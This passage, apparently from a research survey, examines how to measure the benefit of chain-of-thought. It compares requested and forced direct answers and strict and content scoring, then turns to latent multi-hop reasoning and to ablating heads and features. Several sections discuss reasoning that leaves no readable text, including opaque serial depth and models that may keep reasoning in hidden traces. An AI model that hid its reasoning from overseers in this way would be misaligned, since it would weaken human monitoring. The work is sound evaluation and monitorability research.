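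The clearest case in the panel is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When asked for a direct answer, it replied at length to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, so asking and forcing should have given about the same accuracy. It scored 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers began the answer for it. Reasoning can't explain the higher score, because the forced answers were the ones that left no room to reason. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports a similar effect, where beginning the reply raised accuracy more than adding instructions to the prompt, and attributes the gain to the model putting its answer in the expected form. In such cases, forcing an answer gives a smaller drop than asking for one.

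Forcing can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to reasoning. When Lei and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash not to reason, it replied to every yes-or-no question with only the answer, and its accuracy stayed within a point of its usual level, a little over 80%. When they forced a different version of the model to answer directly by beginning the answer for it, accuracy on these questions was 56%. In 28% of the replies, the answer box had no usable answer. In one, the model left the box empty and wrote "no" after it. If only the box were scored, those replies would look like evidence that yes-or-no questions require written reasoning.

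The cutoff can also cause errors. The reply "10 × 3/2" contained the right multiplier, so the model may have known the answer and only misjudged what belonged in the box. Lei and colleagues did not cut replies short, and in 17% of the free-answer replies the model later wrote another box that differed from the first. In some of those replies the model corrected itself after working through the problem, which is the reasoning a cutoff is meant to remove. But a model might also use the extra text only to fix the format of its answer.

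Evaluators can reduce these problems by testing several openings before the main experiment. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) forced answers to multiple-choice questions more strictly, by closing the model's reasoning trace, opening an answer field and allowing one token. It used the opening that most often led the model to reply immediately with one of the four letters. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues also restricted the model's output to the permitted answers, so that every forced answer was readable. Switching from requested answers to these forced answers still reversed the order of 21% of model pairs, so unreadable answers did not cause the reversals.

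A company that will ask its model for short answers should measure the drop using requested answers, because that is how the model will run. Forced answers are a better starting point for finding out how much a benchmark depends on written reasoning, provided the evaluator also checks whether forcing them damaged the format.

### Strict and content scoring

The scoring rule can change the drop as much as the choice between asking for a direct answer and forcing one. Strict scoring counts a correct answer only if it is in the required format, here a box. Content scoring also counts correct answers in the wrong format, such as a number without a box. Human raters checked 215 answers that content scoring had accepted and strict scoring had rejected, and judged 98.1% of them correct.

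These are average accuracies over the panel. The strict figures come from subtracting the reported gap between the two scores.

| Benchmark and scoring | Requested | Forced | Chain-of-thought | Drop against requested | Drop against forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, strict | 33.3% | 25.1% | 77.0% | 43.7 | 51.9 |
| GSM8K, content | 35.1% | 25.5% | 81.1% | 46.0 | 55.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, strict | 33.9% | 40.0% | 46.8% | 12.9 | 6.8 |
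| BIG-Bench Hard, content | 54.4% | 52.7% | 71.4% | 17.0 | 18.7 |

The scoring method makes little difference on GSM8K, where most answers were in the right format. On BIG-Bench Hard, the drop against forced answers is 6.8 points under strict scoring and 18.7 under looser scoring. Models often left out the box or filled it incorrectly on those tasks. Strict scoring penalised answers with reasoning most, because these errors were more common after chain-of-thought than when the researchers had already opened the box.

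This also explains why the correction did not help on BIG-Bench Hard under strict scoring, where 70 pairs were in the wrong order with it and 68 without it. Many short requested answers were correct but had no box, so requested answers scored well below forced ones. With content scoring, the correction cut the number of pairs in the wrong order from 85 to 47.

The size of the contrast between the two benchmarks depends on whether answers are requested or forced and on how they are scored. The drop on GSM8K exceeds the drop on BIG-Bench Hard by 29 points with requested answers and content scoring, and by 45 points with forced answers and strict scoring. A smaller contrast could easily disappear when these choices change.

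### What a report of a drop should state

Ariel and colleagues recommend that any report of which models benefit from chain-of-thought state how the evaluator obtained the direct answers and give each model's w. A report comparing benchmarks should give w separately for each one, along with the cutoff for counting an answer as long. Measuring w takes little work. On mathematics, values from 50 questions correlated at 0.99 with those from the full run.

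An evaluation needs to report the exact request for a direct answer, any words the evaluator wrote into the reply, the token limit, the stopping rule and any differences in these between models. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote the start of the answer for open-weight models but could only ask closed ones, such as the GPT series, to answer directly. Both methods count as direct answering, but comparing the two groups would mix the drop from forcing a direct answer with the drop from asking for one.

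Readers also need the accuracy in every condition, not just the difference, and the share of replies that had no readable answer. If strict and content scoring give different drops, the report should include both. Where the model allows it, the report should also give the drop for requested direct answers and the drop for forced ones, since a gap between them suggests that the model kept reasoning despite the request or that forcing disturbed its replies.

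Because w misses any reasoning in a hidden trace, the report should also give the number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI's interface returns that number with each response, although it hides the reasoning itself. Ariel and colleagues checked Qwen4-Max and found no billed reasoning tokens in any of its 39,300 replies on the four benchmarks.

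## Tests on which models score higher without reasoning

In most of the earlier cases where models scored higher without reasoning, the difference was small or the models were older and weaker. Two studies from 2026 found the same effect in much newer models, on tests that seem to require careful inference. In one, four models scored 27 points higher on average without reasoning. In the other, turning reasoning on lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on simple logic questions by 6 points.

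### Raven-style matrices

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test made up of 3-by-3 grids of patterns, each missing its bottom-right cell. The solver works out the rules that govern the rows and columns, then picks the piece that completes the grid. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted this test for language models, along with tests of working memory and of switching between rules.

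In the text version, each cell contains a string of characters. In one grid, for example, the strings in a column have 2, 3 and then 4 uppercase vowels. A program generated 200 grids, and models completed them both by choosing from eight options and by writing the missing string. Any written string that satisfies all the rules for the cell counts as correct. The image version has 140 grids of shapes, also with eight options.

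The researchers ran four models with their default reasoning and again with reasoning disabled.

| Model | Eight options, reasoning | Eight options, direct | Drop | Drop, free answer | Drop, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 69.0% | −16.5 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.5% | 69.0% | −18.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| GLM 4.6V | 32.0% | 63.5% | −31.5 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| GLM 4.5V | 3.5% | 46.0% | −42.5 | 0.0 | 11.4 |

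The result for the eight-option text version is statistically significant (p = .021) in a paired t-test on the four models' changes. The test has only four observations, one per model, but the individual changes are also large. The smallest, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is 33 questions out of 200, which is more than three standard errors even without allowing for the pairing.

The other two formats showed no clear effect. The average drop was about 1 point for free answers (p = .83) and 5 points for images (p = .17). GLM 4.5V got no free answers right in either condition, so its results don't inform that comparison. On images, guessing would score 12.5%, and three of the four models scored between 10% and 19% with reasoning, so their scores had little room to fall.

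### Did the options mislead the models?

Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that long reasoning makes models overcomplicate a choice among a few explicit options and draws them towards wrong ones. Some of the reasoning traces they print show overcomplication. In one, the rule was about types of characters, but Gemini 3 Pro counted 6, 10 and 13 characters in the strings in a row, looked for an arithmetic progression, and chose the wrong option.

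However, if reasoning led models to settle on the wrong rule, they should also write the wrong string, but reasoning did not lower free-answer scores overall. Another experiment also suggests that overcomplication is not the main cause. It left reasoning on and gave the models a list of the kinds of rule to look for, which should discourage far-fetched ones. The same four models gained only 4 points on average, compared with 27 from disabling reasoning.

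The distractors may reveal the correct answer. The program makes all seven by altering the correct string, such as by swapping two neighbouring characters or changing the first one, so two distractors usually differ more from each other than from the correct string. A model could often find the answer by picking the option most like the others, without looking at the grid. If it reasons from the grid instead, it relies on rules it may have got wrong. That would explain why removing reasoning helped only in the text version with options. An evaluator could test this conjecture with premise removal, by showing the eight options without the grid and checking whether accuracy stays well above chance (12.5%).

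Models could also score lower with reasoning because they run out of tokens before finishing their replies. For models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the prompt allowed 30,000 tokens of thinking, and nothing enforced that budget. Haznitrama and colleagues had already turned reasoning off for two other models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, because they used up their output limits. With reasoning, GLM 4.5V got 7 of 200 questions right, compared with about 25 expected from guessing, so it probably gave no usable answer to most of them.

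If reasoning made no difference to the accuracy of finished replies, the share of unfinished replies needed to explain the whole result would be 92% for GLM 4.5V, 50% for GLM 4.6V, 27% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study reports only accuracy for this test, so readers can't check these shares against actual counts. Unfinished replies seem a better explanation for the two GLM models than for Gemini, which scored 11 points higher with reasoning when it had to write the string.

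It is also unclear how much reasoning the ablation removed from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's reasoning can't be turned off, so the researchers told it to respond immediately, without reasoning steps. It may have kept reasoning in its hidden trace, as the models in Ku's study did when told to give only a letter. The prompt in the reasoning condition asked for a written explanation as well, so the comparison for this model may be between more and less reasoning.

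An evaluator could test the distractor explanation by having the model write the missing string before seeing the options. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tried something similar on questions about what other people believe or intend. Reasoning models often worked backwards from the options to justify one of them. Distractors misled them less when they had to reason to a conclusion before matching it to an option. Options can therefore mislead a model that reasons, but nobody has shown that they did so on the matrices.

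### GPT-5.4 and the quantifier questions

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests whether models answer logically equivalent questions consistently. Its benchmark has 350 base questions, 50 in each of seven categories, and four reformulations of each question. For example, the premise "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Models can answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". A base question and its reformulations form a family, and a model counts as consistent on a family if it gets all five versions right.

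They ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high".

| Measure | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all base questions | 98.9% | 92.9% | −6.0 |
| Accuracy, base questions without quantifiers | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.0 |
| Accuracy, all versions of quantifier questions | 98.0% | 52.4% | −45.6 |
| Consistency, all families | 86.6% | 86.6% | 0.0 |
| Consistency, families without quantifiers | 85.7% | 97.7% | 12.0 |

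The whole net loss of 6 points comes from the category about quantifiers, which are words such as "all" and "some". GPT-5.4 got 47 of the 50 base questions in this category right without reasoning and 26 with it. Across all 250 quantifier questions, including the reformulations, the model answered "Cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it. All of these answers are wrong according to the answer key. With reasoning on, the model made no other kind of error in this category.

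Outside the quantifier category, reasoning made the model much more consistent across reformulations, although base accuracy was too close to 100% to show the benefit. On questions with nested negation, such as whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals, the model got every version right in 50% of families without reasoning and 94% with it. An evaluator who looked only at base accuracy would have seen a higher score without reasoning and missed this improvement.

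### What the answer key assumes

Gu and Chen don't print a quantifier question, so the following example is invented. The premise is "All the parcels in the van are fragile." The question is "Is it true that some of the parcels in the van are fragile?"

Most people would say yes. A model that translates the item into modern logic would write the premise as

∀x (P(x) → F(x)),

meaning that anything that is a parcel in the van is fragile, and the proposed conclusion as

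∃x (P(x) ∧ F(x)),

meaning that at least one thing is both a parcel in the van and fragile. It would then look for a case in which the premise is true and the conclusion false. An empty van is such a case, because it contains no parcel that breaks the rule and no fragile parcel either. If the van contains one fragile parcel, both statements are true. The premise doesn't say whether the van is empty, so the careful answer is "Cannot be determined".

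In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, the answer is "yes" because traditional logic assumes that the things a general statement is about exist, an assumption called existential import. An answer key with "yes" for the parcel question relies on this assumption, but the model isn't told to make it.

Benchmark designers often adopt this convention. The competition with 960 believable and unbelievable syllogisms used it, according to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one entry. The entrants used a theorem prover that follows modern logic, so they had to add statements such as "some A is B" to make its results match the answer key. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) makes the same assumption for its syllogisms and notes that this affects some labels.

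Whether a model scores higher without reasoning can depend on the answer key. Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested models on the 24 forms of syllogism that are valid in traditional logic. Only 15 of them are valid in modern logic, because the other 9 require existential import. They scored the same answers with both a traditional and a modern key. On English syllogisms about things that exist, turning off thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 21 points under the traditional key (from 64.8% to 85.5%) but lowered it by about 28 points under the modern key (from 97.7% to 69.6%).

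Those four scores also show which answers changed. Without thinking, the model accepted about 94% of the syllogisms that are valid in both logics and 71% of those that need existential import. With thinking, it accepted all of the first group and 6% of the second. The model was then applying modern logic almost perfectly, though this looks like a failure of reasoning under the traditional key.

Something similar may have happened to GPT-5.4. Gu and Chen describe the inferences it rejected as valid "universal/existential inferences", which could well include steps from "all" to "some". In both studies, the shift also depended on built-in reasoning. Zang and colleagues found that asking ordinary models to think step by step moved them only partway towards modern logic. In Gu and Chen's study, a similar request left GPT-5.4's overall consistency unchanged.

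But existential import probably doesn't explain all 119 answers. OpenAI's o4-mini, which also reasons before it answers, missed only 5 of the 350 base questions, so it refused at most 5 of the quantifier questions, while GPT-5.4 refused 24. GPT-5.4's refusals also varied across versions of the same questions, from 38 out of 50 for double negation to only 5 out of 50 for the contrapositive (the kind of rewording in the rain example). An answer key that assumes existence should lead to similar numbers of refusals in every version, unless the rewording changes which things have to exist.

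Some quantifier questions don't need the assumption. If all the parcels in the van are fragile, then the answer to "Is any parcel in the van not fragile?" is "no", even if the van is empty, so "Cannot be determined" would be a mistake. Gu and Chen interpret the whole pattern as overcautious hedging of this kind. They could check by adding a premise such as "There is at least one parcel in the van". If GPT-5.4 then answered "yes" to the original question, its first answer was defensible but marked wrong, whereas if it still answered "Cannot be determined", its reasoning was at fault.

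### Five explanations for a small or negative drop

The matrices and the quantifier questions illustrate several of the ways in which a test can end up with a small or negative drop.

| Explanation | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Recall or a shortcut gives the answer at once | The model still answers correctly when the evaluator removes the premises |
| The item is easy enough to solve without written steps | The model answers new items correctly but fails without the premises, and the drop grows as items need more steps |
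| Reasoning introduces errors | Traces reach the right answer and then abandon it for a wrong one |
| The key or format penalises careful answers | The errors share one answer or have no readable answer, and disappear when the evaluator states the missing assumption or raises the token limit |
| The difference is noise | Two runs under the same condition differ by as much |

Recall and easy items can explain a drop near zero but not a reliably negative one, because a model that can answer correctly without reasoning should still do so when it reasons. For the drop to be negative, something must make its answers score worse when it reasons. The explanations can also combine. For example, on the matrices, a shortcut could supply the right answer and reasoning could then lead the model away from it.

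*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that ordinary chat models outscored thinking models on LogiQA2, a successor to LogiQA, and suggests that such tasks mainly reward pattern recognition. Errors introduced by reasoning or mistakes in the answer key would produce the same scores, so the scores alone don't show which explanation is right. The comparison is also between separate models, so their training may account for some of the difference.

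Reading the reasoning traces is more informative than comparing overall scores. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) tracked whether models would have been right if they had stopped at each point in their reasoning. About 100 steps after a trace first reached the correct answer, the chance that it was still correct had fallen to about 20%. Stopping Qwen3 at the best point would have raised its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 55.8% to 77.9%. Some of that gain comes from choosing the stopping point in hindsight, since a model that wavers between a few options will sometimes land on the right one by luck. Full reasoning still beat answering without reasoning on GPQA, so reasoning can introduce many errors even on a benchmark where it raises the overall score.

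### The sign varies by category and model

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple string operations, such as counting characters. In one task, the model must say whether a string reads the same forwards and backwards. Qwen3.6-27B answered 800 of these questions with thinking on and off, and with different numbers of examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking on | Thinking off | Drop |
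|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 91.9% | 3.6 |
| One | 81.9% | 89.9% | −8.0 |
| Four | 88.6% | 95.2% | −6.6 |

The same model's drop on this task is positive without examples and negative with them. Noise doesn't plausibly explain the result with four examples. The reported odds ratio and accuracies imply that the model answered 55 questions correctly only without thinking and 2 only with it. Errors in the reasoning are the most likely cause, since every reply was readable and the answer key is indisputable. With thinking on, the model called 91 of the 400 palindromes non-palindromes but never made the opposite mistake. The examples may have encouraged the model to cut its thinking short, which a comparison of trace lengths could confirm. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on this task or on three others where its scores were already close to 100%.

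*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests models on 100 short brainteasers in 20 categories. In one, the model must decide whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. Overall, thinking raised accuracy by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6. On questions that depend on the scope of a word, such as "exactly" rather than "at least", thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points and lowered Claude's by 20.0. On questions about everyday physics, it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points and left Claude's unchanged.

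Tang attributes the losses to overthinking, in which reasoning leads a model away from a correct first answer, but noise could explain them equally well. Each category has only five questions, and although the paper describes ten runs per question, its totals of 300 answers per model imply three. Each category score is therefore based on 15 answers, and Claude's 20-point loss amounts to three answers. A single question could account for the loss if Claude answered it correctly in all three runs without thinking and incorrectly in all three with thinking.

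## Reasoning without written steps, and switching it off inside the model

A model that answers immediately may still chain several inferences internally, and a compliance check can't detect them because they leave no text. Researchers have looked for this latent reasoning with questions that models must answer immediately. Others have tried to disable reasoning inside the network, an approach that doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

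### Chaining inferences within the layers

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of asking which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. To answer without written steps, a model has to retrieve the age in its earlier layers so that later layers can use it to look up the element. Each lookup is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. The number of layers is fixed, so a long enough chain of hops needs more layers than the model has.

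Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a way to measure that limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as written text. The limit depends on the model's architecture, and Redwood Research wants developers to disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked inside four open models for signs of such a chain. In a typical problem, A is true, B is false, and C is "not A or not B". The model must give the truth value of C as its next token. The researchers overwrote the internal signals for one part of the prompt at a time, layer by layer. Overwriting the facts disrupted the answer mainly in early layers, overwriting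 the logical expression mainly in middle layers, and overwriting the question mainly in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt.

Each problem also had a second version in which changing one fact reversed the right answer. A model that ignored that fact would never get both right, and one that guessed would do so 25% of the time. Qwen3-14B got both right in 76.6% of pairs, so it must often have used the premises. Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 38.4%. Putting the expression before the facts cut Qwen3-14B's figure to 52.8%, although the logic was the same.

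### Answering through the choice of language

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, designed a benchmark that gives models no chance to write out their working. One prompt tells the model to respond in a foreign language, such as Italian, if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if the reverse is true. An unrelated question follows. The language of the model's first word shows which sum it treated as larger.

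The benchmark has 250 items in each of eight categories, including arithmetic, logic, and spatial and social reasoning. Each item appears in two orders, for 4,000 in total. The correct reply was always in a language other than the prompt's, so models had to overcome their tendency to reply in the language of the prompt. Hagendorff and Fabi excluded models that could work out the right language in a thinking trace before replying.

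GPT-4.5 did best of the 18 models, with about 75% correct. Grok-2 scored 67.2%, Llama 3.1 405B 65.6% and Llama 4 Scout 11.5%. Newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54.2%, compared with 61.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These scores have no ordinary chance level, because a model that always replied in English would get 0% and one that always switched language would get 100%. As a control, Hagendorff and Fabi ran 800 items on which English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5%. This rules out indiscriminate switching as the main explanation, but a model that never switched would score 100% on the control. A more informative measure is how much more often a model switches when it should than when it shouldn't. If GPT-4.5 matched the average control score, it switched on 75% of the items where it should have and 13.5% of those where it shouldn't have, a gap of about 61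 points.

Some items also need more recall than inference. One asks whether sound travels faster in solids than in gases, and a logic item restates a textbook rule about forbidden actions. The model still has to connect the fact to the instruction about language, but this takes little deduction.

A further test used sums with increasingly large numbers, which a model should eventually get wrong if it can't compute the answer internally. The model had to reply in English if a stated result was correct and in another language if it wasn't. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy fell by 48% as the numbers grew, and GPT-4.5's by only 5.9%. But the stated result was always wrong, so a model could pass by always switching languages. That may be how GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8% here after scoring 39.9% on the main benchmark. Hagendorff and Fabi also suspect that it used a shortcut.

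### Two hops and three hops

Models can also use shortcuts to answer multi-hop questions. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may answer "the United States" without working out the year, because her name often appeared near that country's in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore dropped questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

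Another solution is to teach the model new facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking them questions that combined two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real. For example, a model might learn that a made-up person was born in Lisbon and then name the river that runs through her birthplace. It can't have memorized that answer, so success is strong evidence of latent reasoning. The failures with two invented facts show that this ability doesn't extend to every pair of facts a model has learned.

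Newer models do better with facts they already know. In Greenblatt's multi-hop test, from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without writing any steps. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Earlier work had found that models rarely succeeded except through memorized answers and shortcuts, so the ability seems to have grown considerably, though Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

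Accuracy falls more from two hops to three than it would if every hop succeeded independently with the same probability p. In that case, two-hop accuracy would be p² and three-hop accuracy p³. Gemini's two-hop accuracy of 60% implies a p of about 0.77, which predicts 46% on three hops, but it scored 34%. For Opus 4, the prediction is 17% and the result was 7%. The models may not have enough layers for a third hop, or the three-hop questions may have involved more obscure facts.

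### When the drop shrinks because models improved

As models get better at reasoning without written steps, a small drop may no longer mean that a benchmark requires little reasoning. In an invented example, every item on a benchmark needs two deductions. An older model scores 95% with written reasoning and 35% without it, a drop of 60 points. A newer model scores 97% and 85%, a drop of 12. The items still need two deductions, but the newer model can make most of those deductions without writing them down. The drop therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark, and a figure from 2024 is a poor guide to how a model from late 2026 would respond to the same ablation.

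The same shrinkage would appear if the newer model had memorized the answers, as may have happened on GSM8K. New items with a controlled number of steps can distinguish the two explanations. If the newer model reasons latently, its direct answers should be accurate on short chains and get worse as the chains lengthen, and more capable models should stay accurate on longer chains.

It also helps to measure a model's ability to reason without written steps separately from the benchmark under test. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, proposes a scale based on how long problems take people to solve. A model's time horizon is the solving time at which it gets half the problems right without writing out any steps. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the solving times for a typical AIME participant. If its estimates were all too long by the same factor, every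 model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the growth rate between models would be unaffected.

Even irrelevant text in the prompt may affect this ability. Greenblatt also tried adding filler after a problem, such as counting from 1 to a chosen number, to give models more room to compute before they answered. Filler adds positions at which the network can compute in parallel, but it doesn't make the chain of layers longer. The improvement could come from this extra computation or from a change in how the model interprets the prompt. Either way, evaluators who compare direct answers across benchmarks should keep any filler the same.

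### Disabling attention heads

Researchers with access to a model's weights can disable parts of the network and see which benchmark scores fall. So far they have mostly done this on open models that are small by current standards. They sometimes target attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that models use when they write out a deduction.

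1. They generated problems from lettered facts and rules, such as "O is true" and "If O then U". Models were least certain at three decisions: which known fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply.
2. For each decision, they made pairs of prompts in which a small change altered the correct next token.
3. They copied one head's output from the original run into the altered run and measured how far the model's prediction moved back towards the original.
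4. They selected the heads with the largest effects, about 3% of the total across the three decisions.
5. They set the output of those heads to zero and tested the models on ProntoQA, ProofWriter and MMLU.

The score in the third step is

(Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_original − Δ_altered),

where Δ is how strongly the model prefers the original token to the altered one. A score of 0 means that the head had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference.

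As controls, the researchers disabled an equal number of random heads and, separately, random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Disabling the selected heads had a far larger effect. The table shows accuracy with the selected heads disabled and the share of replies that kept the required format for written steps.

| Model | ProntoQA accuracy | ProntoQA format kept | ProofWriter accuracy | ProofWriter format kept |
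|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 35.0% | 99.8% | 41.0% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 100% | 33.3% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 15.8% | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 2.8% | 33.3% | 1.3% |
| Chance level | 50% | | 33.3% | |

Phi-4 kept writing what looked like proofs, but the steps were wrong. On the lettered problems, every reply had the right format but no correct inference steps. A compliance check based on length or layout would have counted these replies as reasoning.

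The damage went beyond deduction. A model that could no longer deduce but still answered "true" or "false" should score about 50% on ProntoQA, and phi-4 scored 35%. When asked whether Rex is large, phi-4 made up categories called "pmpus" and "lmpus" and then judged whether Rex was a lmpus, so it had also stopped reading the problem correctly. Llama scored 0% because its replies repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Disabling only the heads for choosing a rule, about a third as many, left phi-4 with 26.2% on ProntoQA, lower than with all three groups disabled. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how much deduction each ablation removed.

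Nguyen and colleagues use MMLU for comparison and report that the effect on it is much smaller than on the logic tests, but not negligible. This supports the view that ProntoQA and ProofWriter depend more on these heads. But the researchers identified the heads using rule-and-fact problems much like those in the two logic tests, so some of the contrast may come from that similarity in form. They also note that setting a head to zero can push the network into states it never normally enters, which may itself do damage.

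This experiment disrupted written reasoning, because the models wrote out their steps. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that answered immediately, replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros. When they disabled the 64 most important heads of each of three types, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 53.0%, about the level of guessing. Disabling random heads outside those types barely changed the model's preference for the right answer. In Mistral 7B, disabling random heads also did serious damage, so the experiment can't show that the selected heads had a special role there.

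### Weakening ten abilities

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to check whether benchmarks measure what they are said to measure.

1. They defined ten abilities, including deduction, long-term knowledge and temporal reasoning, and had o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each.
2. They trained the model briefly on one ability's questions to estimate how important each weight is to that ability, then discarded the trained version.
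3. In the original model, they set the top 1.024% of weights to zero. They did this only in the feed-forward parts of the layers, because removing attention weights as well made the text incoherent.
4. They ran the weakened model on ten benchmarks and repeated the process for each ability.

The importance of a weight θ is |∂L/∂θ · θ|, where L is the model's error on the ability's questions. This approximates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. The result for each benchmark is an Ability Impact Score,

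(P − P_weakened) / (P − P_chance),

where P is accuracy. It is the share of above-chance accuracy lost, the same correction used earlier for a drop. These are some of the scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Weakened ability | LogiQA | BIG-Bench logical deduction | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.075 |
| Quantitative reasoning | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| Long-term knowledge | −0.010 | 0.047 | 0.091 |
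| Temporal reasoning | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| Commonsense and causal reasoning | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.058 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that LogiQA relies most on temporal and commonsense reasoning and only modestly on deduction, but the differences are tiny. LogiQA has four options, so a model can score at most 75 points above chance. The gap between scores of 0.033 and 0.019 is therefore at most about 1 percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from noise even with a thousand questions. They also report that weakening some abilities raised LogiQA accuracy by 1 to 2 points, but the lowest score in the table, −0.010, corresponds to a gain of at most about 0.7 points.

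The published scores don't always match the accuracies either. Weakening the ability to recall details from a passage lowered accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, from 17.9% to 12.0%. Those accuracies give a score of 0.33, but the published score is 0.088. For the same ability on GSM8K, the accuracies give 0.049, but the published score is 0.072. The ranking of the abilities may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

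The study also doesn't report a control that removes random weights. All ten abilities have scores between 0.044 and 0.091 on GSM8K, which could mean that arithmetic problems use each ability a little, or that removing any 1% of influential weights lowers performance by about that much. The researchers expected the abilities to overlap, and the same weights could serve several of them. A useful check would be to test each weakened model on all ten question sets and see whether its performance drops most on the set for the ability that was targeted.

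They do report that the three models had similar profiles, with an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. But by their formula, two profiles of random scores would have a similarity of roughly 0.8, so 0.64 isn't evidence of agreement.

The labels are also somewhat circular. Ten volunteers matched sample questions to the intended abilities 92.2% of the time, which shows that the deduction questions look like deduction to people, but not that the model answers them by deduction. If the model uses a shortcut instead, the method finds the weights behind the shortcut and labels them "deduction". A benchmark that can be solved by the same shortcut then appears to test deduction.

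### Suppressing the features behind chain-of-thought

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids ability labels by comparing the same model with and without a chain-of-thought prompt.

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time.
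2. They ran GSM8K training questions with both prompts and looked for the features whose activity differed most.
3. In Qwen3-4B, they subtracted the contributions of the top 25 features at one layer, both while the model read the chain-of-thought prompt and while it wrote its reply.
4. They compared accuracy with and without this suppression.

The tests were GSM8K, GPQA and one BIG-Bench Hard task, which involves putting three objects in order.

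| | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard task | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 34.5% | 83.2% | 32.8% |
| Chain-of-thought | 61.1% | 98.8% | 18.8% |
| Chain-of-thought, features suppressed | 12.1% | 62.8% | 21.7% |
| Average tokens, before and after suppression | 421, 479 | 458, 401 | 510, 476 |

The replies stayed long while accuracy on the first two tests collapsed, so length alone didn't produce the right answers. He and colleagues say accuracy rose slightly on GPQA because chain-of-thought had given little benefit there.

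The GPQA result is weak evidence for that. Guessing would score 25%, but the model scored 18.8% with chain-of-thought. Its replies averaged 510 tokens with almost no variation, which suggests that a limit of about 512 cut most of them off before they reached an answer. The researchers also tested a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. That model's GPQA replies averaged over 3,500 tokens, and chain-of-thought raised its accuracy from 34.3% to 42.9%. The same token limit may explain part of the fall on GSM8K, where suppression made the replies longer. It is less likely to explain the result on the BIG-Bench Hard task, where the replies got shorter.

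On GSM8K and the BIG-Bench Hard task, suppression also pushed accuracy more than 20 points below that of direct answers. If suppression had removed only the benefit of written steps, accuracy should have fallen to about the direct-answer level. The extra loss means that suppression also disrupted latent reasoning or damaged something unrelated, such as the model's ability to read the question. Suppressing 25 random features of similar strength would help distinguish these explanations.

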